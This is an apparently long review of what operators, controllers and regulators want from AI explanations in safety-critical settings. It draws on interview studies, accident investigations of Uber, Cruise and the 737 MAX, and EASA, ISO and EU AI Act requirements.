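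The dashboard also showed the accuracy of past forecasts as ranges, which some operators mistook for the limits within which the process should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, the operators generally did not use the ranges to judge the forecast. A display can therefore satisfy a request for limits of validity without affecting how users judge the forecast. The study included a forward simulation test, but the 2024 paper concentrates on the interviews.

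### Developers, managers and engineers

For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes about explanations at every stage from collecting data to maintaining a model in service. Each remote interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. According to the paper's text, 19 participants were data scientists, but its table lists 11 data scientists and 19 people from industrial automation. The table also lists managers, salespeople, researchers, safety and certification engineers, two service technicians and one domain expert, but has no category for plant operators.

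*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) advises designers to consult representative samples of all stakeholders, especially end users and operators. It adds that too much detail could delay an operator's decision at a critical moment, a problem that a data scientist debugging a model doesn't have.

Decker and colleagues list 14 things that participants wanted from explanations when monitoring and maintaining an AI system. Sorted by the three kinds of request, the list looks like this:

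| Kind of request | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, or an understanding of the model | 5 | Why it gave a result, which features mattered, the root cause of an error |
| Limits of validity | 2 | How certain a result is, whether the data have shifted |
| Advance notice of the model's behaviour | 0 | |
| Consequences of not acting | 1 | What-if scenarios |
| Other help | 6 | The urgency of an incident, recommended actions, how to adjust the model |

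These figures count items on a list. The paper does not report how many people asked for each one, so a request made by 30 participants would count the same as a request made by one. The researchers also began with hypotheses such as "XAI improves AI testing", where XAI means explainable AI, so the interviews may have drawn out uses for explanations more readily than other ways of meeting the same needs.

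Participants disagreed about whether a certifier needs to understand a system. Some recommended testing it on hidden data and ignoring how it works, while others expected authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth. The data scientists said explanations helped them check whether a model had learned meaningful relationships. Explanations were often less helpful for deciding whether a model was ready for use, which depends partly on how it will behave on unfamiliar data.

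Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, interviewed four engineers at the chip maker Infineon for about 15 minutes each. The interviews were about software that predicts properties of a chip, such as film thickness, without measuring them. All four engineers considered explainability essential. They wanted to know why errors happened and where to look for them. They also asked for defined limits, external validation and an email alert when the system needed checking again.

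One engineer said they would first run the AI alongside the existing procedures and compare the results. Staff would learn when to expect errors without being given any reasons, much as the compressor operator's colleague learned his adviser's habits over two winters. They would learn faster in a factory that measures many chips a day than in a plant where the important failures are rare.

### What air traffic controllers asked for

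The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has studied explanations for air traffic controllers, but its main published account of their requirements is based on earlier literature, not interviews. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) collects 521 records and closely examines 48 articles. It concludes that people without a background in AI mainly need to know why a system produced a result. Telling users in advance about a system's limits and possible failures could also increase acceptance.

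The review's search terms included "explainability", "traceability" and "acceptance", but not "predictability", so it could easily have missed studies in which operators asked to know what would happen next. One included article, on self-steering ships, reported that operators and crew wanted to know the vessel's current state, its intention and when to intervene.

DLR consulted air traffic controllers directly in a related project called LOKI. Bruder's presentation *LOKI* (2024) lists a first workshop with controllers in 2022 and an online survey in 2023. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit*, the project produced a digital air traffic controller, an assistant for pilots, and recommendations for introducing such systems safely.

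An interview study from Singapore gives the clearest counts. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system detected a conflict between two aircraft and suggested a solution. For each of 11 purposes, they said whether they would need an explanation. The paper gives clear numbers for nine of them:

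| Purpose | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Finding out why the AI treated two similar conflicts differently | 6 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| Adjusting the AI's advice to suit the traffic | 4 of 8 |
| Weighing whether the advice would disrupt another sector | 4 of 8 |
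| Deciding whether to trust a new system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on demand |
| Following advice they already agreed with | 0 of 8, and 1 on demand |

Controllers ranked the two purposes at the top of the table as least important to their work. They ranked safety highest, although with only eight people the differences were not statistically significant. They wanted a justifying explanation for reports and supervisors, and two noted that the AI could write the report "in a way that protects me". That is reasonable to want from a report, but it would not help them anticipate what the AI would do.

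The third row comes closer to a predictive explanation. A controller who learns why the AI handled two apparently similar conflicts differently also learns something about where its advice changes, knowledge the compressor operator lacked on Thursday. One participant said that understanding a bias or a safety problem in the system would help "in extrapolating to other situations". However, anticipating the AI's next suggestion was not among the 11 purposes, so we can't tell from the study how many participants would have chosen it.

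Advance notice was a prominent request in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026). The researchers held three workshops in Toulouse in 2023 and 2024 with eight expert controllers in all, plus some students. They were designing an assistant that takes over routine tasks when traffic or workload rises. In its most active mode, the assistant starts a task by itself and gives the controller a few seconds to veto it.

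In the last workshop, two controllers reviewed the final prototype. They wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, and one commented that "three minutes becomes uncomfortable". They considered five seconds much too short for a veto and suggested 10 or 15. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the assistant started it. Because these figures come from two people, they are more suitable as starting points for a trial than as requirements.

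The controllers may have asked for advance notice because the Toulouse assistant could change who was responsible for a task while they were planning the next ten minutes of traffic. Fennedy and colleagues' imaginary system only gave advice, which each controller could read before deciding whether to follow it. If this is right, requests for advance notice should become more common in industry as companies let AI systems do more without asking, even if few operators make them today.

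In interviews, users can describe only the information they think they will need. A pilot or an operator is unlikely to ask for information about a failure that nobody has imagined. Accident investigators start from such a failure, and they usually have far better records of it than anyone has of a normal shift.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

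| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classified her as "other", an object it assumed was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause |
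| 0.2 | Ended the pause, began to slow down and sounded an alert |

Changing the label would have mattered less if the system had kept track of her movement. A simple forecast of where a person will be $\tau$ seconds from now is

$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + \hat{v}\,\tau$$

where $x(t)$ is her present position and $\hat{v}$ is her estimated speed, which the system has to work out from earlier positions. Each time Uber's software changed its classification, it stopped using the earlier positions to predict her path. Suppose she was walking at 1.4 metres per second. A forecast that kept her history would move her almost 8 metres across the road in 5.6 seconds, while one that treated her as a new stationary object would leave her where she was. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

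Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because the system sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and they did not want the car to brake violently each time. At 44 miles an hour, the car travelled about 20 metres during the pause. It would have needed about 28 metres to stop if it had braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. The car was roughly 110 metres from the pedestrian when the radar first detected her.

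After the accident, investigators could explain the vehicle's behaviour to within a tenth of a second. The engineers who wrote the rules for tracking and pausing presumably understood each of them. Nobody could realistically have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but a safety analyst who knew the rules could have asked what would happen when someone walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

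The report covers only one death, so it can't show how often the pause may have prevented one, or whether the pause was a bad idea overall. In the preceding 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car. Sudden braking for no reason can cause such collisions.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

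Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to their reports, published together in January 2024, the taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's cars were designed to move out of traffic after some collisions, because a car standing in a lane can cause another crash. If the software had classified the collision correctly, the taxi would have stayed where it was. The woman's legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras, but the software did not keep track of her.

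Exponent could explain the second movement from the car's data. Cruise's engineers knew beforehand that their cars pulled over after certain collisions, so the movement was unexpected only because the software had misjudged what the car had hit. To predict the dragging, someone would have had to imagine a collision in which the person ended up under the car but the software located her beside it.

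The company later estimated how rare this was. In its recall notice of November 2023, Cruise said that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. If such events occur independently and $m$ is the average number of millions of miles between them, the chance of at least one in that distance is

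$$P = 1 - e^{-5/m}$$

This gives 39 per cent for $m = 10$ and 5 per cent for $m = 100$. Cruise could therefore have driven the same distance without such an accident and learned nothing about the fault from its driving record. The estimate also came after the accident, when engineers knew which combination of events to look for.

The case also shows that a company may be able to explain a system's behaviour and still fail to explain it to the people who need to know. Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with regulators, they relied on a video to show it and did not describe it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video.

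In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Waymo's driverless taxis after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of taxis illegally passing its buses, five of them in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to solve the problem. Waymo announced a recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. The update may have reduced the number of violations, but it did not end them. By then it was easy to predict that a taxi would pass a bus illegally again, but much harder to predict which taxi and when.

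### The Boeing 737 MAX

The control function behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was ordinary software with fixed rules, which makes it a useful comparison with AI. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. It stopped if the pilots countered it with the trim switches on their control columns, but started again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading.

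On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automated function that pushes the aircraft's nose down. It activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed among the contributing factors that neither the pilots' manuals nor their training covered MCAS. Boeing had asked to leave it out of the flight crew manual, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed.

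Boeing's engineers could have worked out what MCAS would do for any sensor reading. By the standards of AI, it was completely explainable and its logic was easy to understand. But nobody had told the pilots that the function existed, so its behaviour was as unexplained to them as that of a large neural network.

The engineers' most serious wrong prediction was that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement as a familiar kind of fault and correct it within seconds. In a separate report on these assumptions, the NTSB (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. On Flight 610, the crew had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Testing pilots in those conditions might have shown Boeing how they would behave, which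 even a complete description of the software would not have done.

As with the Cruise taxi, a forecast of how often the fault would recur came only after an accident. According to a report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives (2020), the FAA estimated after the first crash that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 the function contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157 people.

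### Would explanations have prevented these accidents?

In Tempe, an explanation on the dashboard would not have helped the operator, because she was looking at her phone. There is stronger evidence for leaving the car's own emergency braking on. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted this system, but Uber switched it off while its own software was driving. The NTSB report describes 20 simulations of the accident that Volvo ran with its system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

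No one was on board the San Francisco taxi to read an explanation. A predictive explanation might still have helped its engineers before the accident by showing that the car would pull over whenever it registered a struck pedestrian as being to its side. The engineers would also have needed to recognise that the car could get the pedestrian's position wrong.

The 737 MAX is the strongest case for telling users more, but even there the evidence is mixed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and they also knew nothing about MCAS. An off-duty pilot was with them in the cockpit. After several unwanted movements, they understood enough of the behaviour to stop it without knowing its cause. They switched off the motor that moved the tail surface and flew on to Jakarta.

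After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines a description of the fault and instructions for dealing with it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, as the instructions required. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail surface by hand, and after they restored power the function pushed the nose down again. Full information and simulator training from the start might still have saved both flights. Comparing the three flights can't settle this, because they also differed in speed, crew workload and the help the crews had in the cockpit.

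## What safety standards and regulators ask explanations to do

Regulators have to decide what users must know about a system, even though accidents like the 737 MAX crashes do not settle that question. The regulators' documents are evidence of what institutions want explanations to do, but not of whether explanations do it.

### Two audiences in aviation

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper sets objectives for applicants, the companies seeking approval for a system that contains machine learning. Applicants can use it to prepare for the rules that will follow, though EASA does not treat it as definitive guidance.

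EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. It distinguishes two types by audience. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need a detailed view of how the system works. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who use the system at work.

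Developers and investigators want explanations so that they can link inputs causally to outputs, find the model's boundaries, detect bias and reconstruct accidents. For end users, EASA lists only three purposes: building trust, anticipating the AI's behaviour, and understanding its actions and decisions. By including anticipation, the regulator explicitly asks for explanations that help users predict what the AI will do.

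Projects need different kinds of transparency for different purposes. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, Ward describes one project that must, for legal reasons, explain accidents after they happen, and another in which no accident is permissible. The second project may give priority to transparency that lets people predict what the model will do.

Investigators and operators need different information. If a compressor surges at 14:05, an investigator needs the sensor readings at that moment, the software version, the recommendation, what drove it and what the operator saw. EASA wants applicants to record such data, and on an aircraft the memory must survive a crash. But a complete record may not include the thresholds at which the adviser's recommendation changes. The operator needs to know those thresholds before the surge, along with the conditions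 in which nobody has tested the adviser. A card listing them would help her, but the investigator could not use it to find out whether a sensor had failed.

York and EASA disagree about who needs to predict a system's behaviour. According to Ward, developers need to understand the whole model so that they can predict and correct undesirable behaviour, while end users need explanations of individual decisions. EASA includes anticipating the system's behaviour among end users' needs. York's division makes sense where nobody could intervene in time, because then only the developers can prevent an accident. EASA's approach is better for someone who supervises a system as it runs, because explanations of individual decisions did not prepare the compressor operator for what happened on Thursday.

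### What EASA asks of an operational explanation

The concept paper turns operational explainability into ten objectives, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19:

| Objectives | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out the need for explanation for each output that matters to the user's task |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that users can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
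| EXP-13 and 14 | Choose the level of detail, and let users adjust it if the system allows customisation |
| EXP-15 and 16 | Choose the timing, and provide more on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Train users to handle warnings about the system's limits, and tell them about unsafe conditions in time to act |

How much explanation a system needs depends on its level of automation. At Level 1A, the AI improves the information on a display without changing the user's work, so EASA considers its existing design rules sufficient. At Level 1B, the AI helps the user decide, and specific explanations become necessary. The compressor adviser would belong at this level. At Level 2, the system can also act, under the user's full oversight. At Level 3B, there is no end user, so no operational explanation is needed.

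**Relevance.** EASA suggests six things an explanation might contain: the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. Listing the data sources could have exposed the failed temperature sensor. If the adviser had named the sensor that read 140 °C, the operator could have compared it with another thermometer and refused the cut. This would help her judge the current recommendation, which is the aim of EXP-12, but would do little to help her predict the next one. The system's usual reasoning, including the weight of each factor, would be more useful for prediction if the weights stay the same in other cases.

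The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the user's expertise, the time available and the user's trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and anyone in a hurry needs less. EASA also expects people who trust a system to accept less detailed explanations. They probably will, but that is a poor reason to give them less detail. Schuff and colleagues found that people who trusted a program more predicted it less accurately, so the users who trust a system most may need the most detail.

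**Timing.** For EASA, explanation begins before the system is running. In training, users gain "latent explainability", knowledge they later use to interpret the system's behaviour. This is in effect a mental model, and the compressor operator's thresholds would fit well into such training.

During operation, a system should tell users about an action beforehand if it affects how they work. EASA's example is a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. The crew should know before this happens, because it affects the aircraft's performance and could startle them if they don't expect it. Explanations of short-term tactics should also mostly come before the action. In time-critical situations, however, EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations, and the explanation can come afterwards.

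Showing users what a system is about to do, as the displays in the simulator studies did, may not help them predict what it will do on another occasion. For Level 2A systems, EASA also wants users to have time to veto a decision, but it doesn't specify how many seconds. The two controllers in Toulouse found five seconds much too short.

**Validity.** EASA says that explanations must be valid but, unlike for relevance or detail, suggests no way to demonstrate this. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) proposes using human-in-the-loop assessments for AI agents in a simulation of UK airspace. Because planning is a key skill in air traffic controllers' basic training, the agents must also show their plans for people to assess, in a format that imitates the strips controllers use.

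This is a sensible test, and it helps that anyone can compare a displayed plan with what the agent does next. That comparison is essential because an assessor can tell from the plan alone whether it is a good plan, but not whether the agent will follow it.

EASA states the purpose of explanations, but none of its ten objectives requires applicants to measure whether users can anticipate the system's behaviour. A company could meet all ten with a display whose users would fail a forward simulation test. The interview studies on what industrial users wanted explained also left out this kind of measurement.

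### Boundaries and backups

Besides explanations, EASA asks that the system report its confidence in each output. The system should also check that its inputs are within the operational design domain and that its outputs and confidence stay within specified bounds. Applicants must show beforehand that the model performs adequately throughout that domain.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes how demanding this is. EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and one approach it suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. If engineers divide each of $n$ input quantities into $k$ ranges, the number of boxes is

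$$N = k^n$$

Dividing temperature, demand and vibration into ten ranges each gives 1,000 boxes for the compressor adviser. Ten inputs divided the same way give 10 billion, and testing each box once, at one test per second, would take about 317 years. Engineers can exclude physically impossible combinations, such as a very high discharge pressure at a very low temperature, but they have to justify each exclusion.

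EASA expects that applicants will sometimes be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough. In Objective SRM-01, it therefore asks them to decide whether they have done enough on explainability and on learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in how a model learned. The more authority the AI has and the more critical its function, the more likely applicants are to need extra protection. Under SRM-02, this protection can be a monitor that checks the AI's output, disables the AI if necessary and hands over to a traditional backup. A switch that lets the user turn the AI off may sometimes help too.

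EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but allows an applicant who falls short on it to compensate by other means, such as a backup. It explicitly rules out using a backup to make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, that begins to turn this guidance into rules. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

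In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA says the proposal requires operational explainability so that operators understand the system's limitations and can intervene safely. EASA doesn't mention helping them anticipate what the system will do. This is only a press statement, though, and knowing a system's limits does help people anticipate some of its failures. Still, limits are easier to put in a specification than a pilot's expectations are.

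Two restrictions in EASA's proposal may improve predictability more than any display would. The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and it would bar safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change. Operators who had learned from experience how an advisory system behaves would then at least know when to stop relying on that experience.

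Pilots' organisations want a stricter rule. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), its joint position paper with the international pilots' federation, calls for transparent and explainable systems, with humans in full control. The organisations are mainly asking for systems that people can scrutinise, and such systems would not necessarily be predictable.

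EASA released the proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic and knowledge. It also adds Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. As more systems reach Level 3, explanations for the end user can contribute less to safety, which will depend more on the developers and the limits they set.

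In September 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context (EASA, 2026, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*). It suggested asking applicants what a system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, and whether the human role is realistic. It also said that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An engineer who checks every output can work without knowing how the tool produced it.

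### Functional safety in industry

Most industrial plants use functional safety standards, which cover the systems that have to work correctly to keep equipment safe. IEC 61508 is the general standard, but its techniques don't handle black-box software, whose internal structure nobody can analyse, as Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, is meant to help with this problem. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI (ISO/IEC, 2024). The third option may suit the compressor best. The company could leave the adviser unchanged and rely on a conventional controller that opens a valve whenever the flow gets too close to surge.

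The introduction to *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition of the report, says that it is difficult both to explain why machine learning behaves as it does and to guarantee its performance. Where scientists understand the underlying process, engineers can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model and show that it meets the safety requirements. Transparency is valuable here because it makes this demonstration possible, whether or not an operator ever reads an explanation.

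Page counts from the report's contents list are a rough guide to its priorities, and they fit its scope. About two pages cover the degree of transparency and explainability, and "A note on explainable AI" takes up at most one page. About five pages cover architecture, including ways to detect when to switch away from the AI, a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, and redundancy. The report lists "non-predictable nature" among the problems of verification.

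*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) presents interpretability and explainability among several properties, including robustness and verifiability. It lists the questions engineers have to answer about a neural network: what counts as a correct output, which range of inputs they will evaluate, and how they will know when verification is complete. The planned follow-up, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

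Ladkin has two reservations about the report. It is purely informative and sets no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a picture of good practice. He also argues that it describes AI systems too narrowly, as algorithms that use a model to produce something like a prediction. That description doesn't fit the neural network in a modified F-15 fighter flown by NASA, which adjusted the commands to the control surfaces and kept adapting in flight. If Ladkin is right, the report suits a system that makes recommendations better than a controller that moves the compressor's valves itself and gives the operator no chance to refuse.

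### The case for safeguards

The engineering argument for safeguards begins with how little testing can prove. Suppose that a dangerous failure occurs at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours of testing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, engineers need enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 0.05:

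$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The strictest railway functions must have fewer than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours, so $T$ is 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. A thousand identical machines would still need 34 years, with no software updates in that time. Ladkin also notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial.

An explanation doesn't shorten this much, because no display can show that failures are that rare. An independent safeguard can. If the operator accepts $D$ dangerous recommendations a year, and the safeguard fails to stop a fraction $p$ of them, the number of accidents per year is

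$$H = D \times p$$

If the adviser makes three dangerous recommendations a year and the valve controller fails one time in 1,000, the compressor would surge about once in 330 years. Engineers can test a simple controller well enough to support that failure rate, and nobody needs to know why the adviser made its mistakes.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the safeguard failing independently of the AI. Suppose one in 20 dangerous recommendations comes from a faulty sensor that the safeguard also uses, so both fail together. The compressor would then surge about once every six and a half years. This is why EASA says applicants may need to demonstrate that the backup is independent of the AI. A good explanation could also help designers see that both systems rely on the same sensor.

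### Road vehicles and nuclear plants

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), such standards emphasise defining the operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for), detecting when the system has left it, and switching to a safe fallback. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 21448 and the standard for electronic faults to AI in vehicles. It calls for developers to argue, with evidence about data, design and testing, that the AI's errors do not create unacceptable risk.

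SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), by German researchers and companies including Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen, describes explainability as a step beyond safety, in which an already safe system also gives reasons for its actions or advice. Comprehension is the next step, which ensures that people can understand those reasons.

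One of its examples is a car that may drive itself only on stretches of motorway without roadworks. The car has to detect roadworks early enough for the driver to take over safely. Another is a function for roundabouts that works only where drivers generally keep to their lanes, and that should switch itself off in cities like Rome. In both cases the driver needs to know in advance when the system will stop driving. A timely warning is enough for that, without an explanation of how the car detects roadworks, for example.

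In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint considerations for AI. The regulators look at how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be, and they want the design of the wider plant to contain such a failure. The operator's ability to predict the AI is at most a supporting part of the safety argument.

### Documents that ask for reasons

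ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, the specification on explainability, focuses more on the reasons for decisions than on predicting them. Its main examples of what explainability achieves are finding the causes of a wrong decision, checking that a decision was made for the right reasons, and strengthening confidence. However, it also defines simulatability, and its definition of behaviour includes a system's future decisions, so an explanation of behaviour can be predictive.

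Some of the scenarios concern future decisions, such as whether a judge should use a bail assessment tool in upcoming cases. The specification also allows explanations for end users to put comprehension before faithfulness. This may be acceptable for a loan applicant, but it could be dangerous in a control room if the simplified explanation omits the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act mainly requires outputs that people can interpret. Its approach to trustworthiness comes largely from an expert group's guidelines. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) lists the guidelines' seven requirements, which include transparency, human oversight and technical robustness but do not list predictability separately.

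Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. They can notice unexpected performance only if they have an expectation to compare it with, so Article 14 implies some ability to anticipate the system's behaviour, though it doesn't specify how good that ability must be.

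Article 86, the Act's strongest right to an explanation, lets people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions demand an explanation of the AI's role. It does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes gas supply infrastructure like the pipeline. A gas customer who lost supply therefore could not ask for an explanation under this article, though a rejected job applicant could.

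Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 13 and 14 were to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a plant should check the consolidated text before planning around any of them. The two articles don't apply directly to aircraft, trains, ships or cars, but lawmakers have to take them into account when writing rules for those sectors, as EASA is doing with its 2025 proposal.

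### Do safety-critical sectors prefer predictive explanations?

The documents differ in what they mainly demand and in the evidence they accept:

| Document | Main demand | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Understanding and bounded behaviour, with anticipation as a stated purpose | Tests across the operating domain, safety assessment, monitoring |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Bounded behaviour | Tests against acceptance criteria, protective design |
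| ISO/PAS 8800 | Bounded behaviour | A safety argument with data and test results |
| Nuclear regulators' considerations | Bounded behaviour | A safety case for the whole system |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Reasons | None required, since it is guidance on methods |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Understanding of outputs and limits | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment |

The claim that these sectors prefer predictive explanations has some support. Ward argues that if a project cannot tolerate an accident, an explanation that comes after it is too late. EASA lists anticipation among the end user's needs and wants tactical information to come before the action. But York offers guidance rather than a rule, and assigns most of the predicting to developers. Anticipation is also only one of three needs on EASA's list, and EASA's objectives mainly develop the other two.

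Judging by their standards and regulations, safety-critical sectors prefer to know in advance how a system can fail, and they mostly try to find out through tests, operating limits and monitoring. Explanations are one source of this knowledge, but seldom the main one. When regulators and standards bodies ask for explanations, they usually want them to help someone judge the output on the screen.

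This preference has practical reasons. An authority can check whether a backup took over in 1,000 simulated failures, or whether an alarm sounded when the gas became wet. Checking whether pilots can anticipate what a system will do requires a study with pilots, and the result may change after the next round of training. Regulators may also have seen little reason to require such studies while most approved systems only give advice.

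However, a safeguard also acts on its own, often at a critical moment, and can surprise its users as MCAS surprised the Lion Air pilots. If the controller opens the compressor's valve without warning while the operator is following the adviser's recommendation, she may think the valve has failed and try to close it. The safeguard reduces her need to predict the adviser, provided someone has told her when the valve will open.
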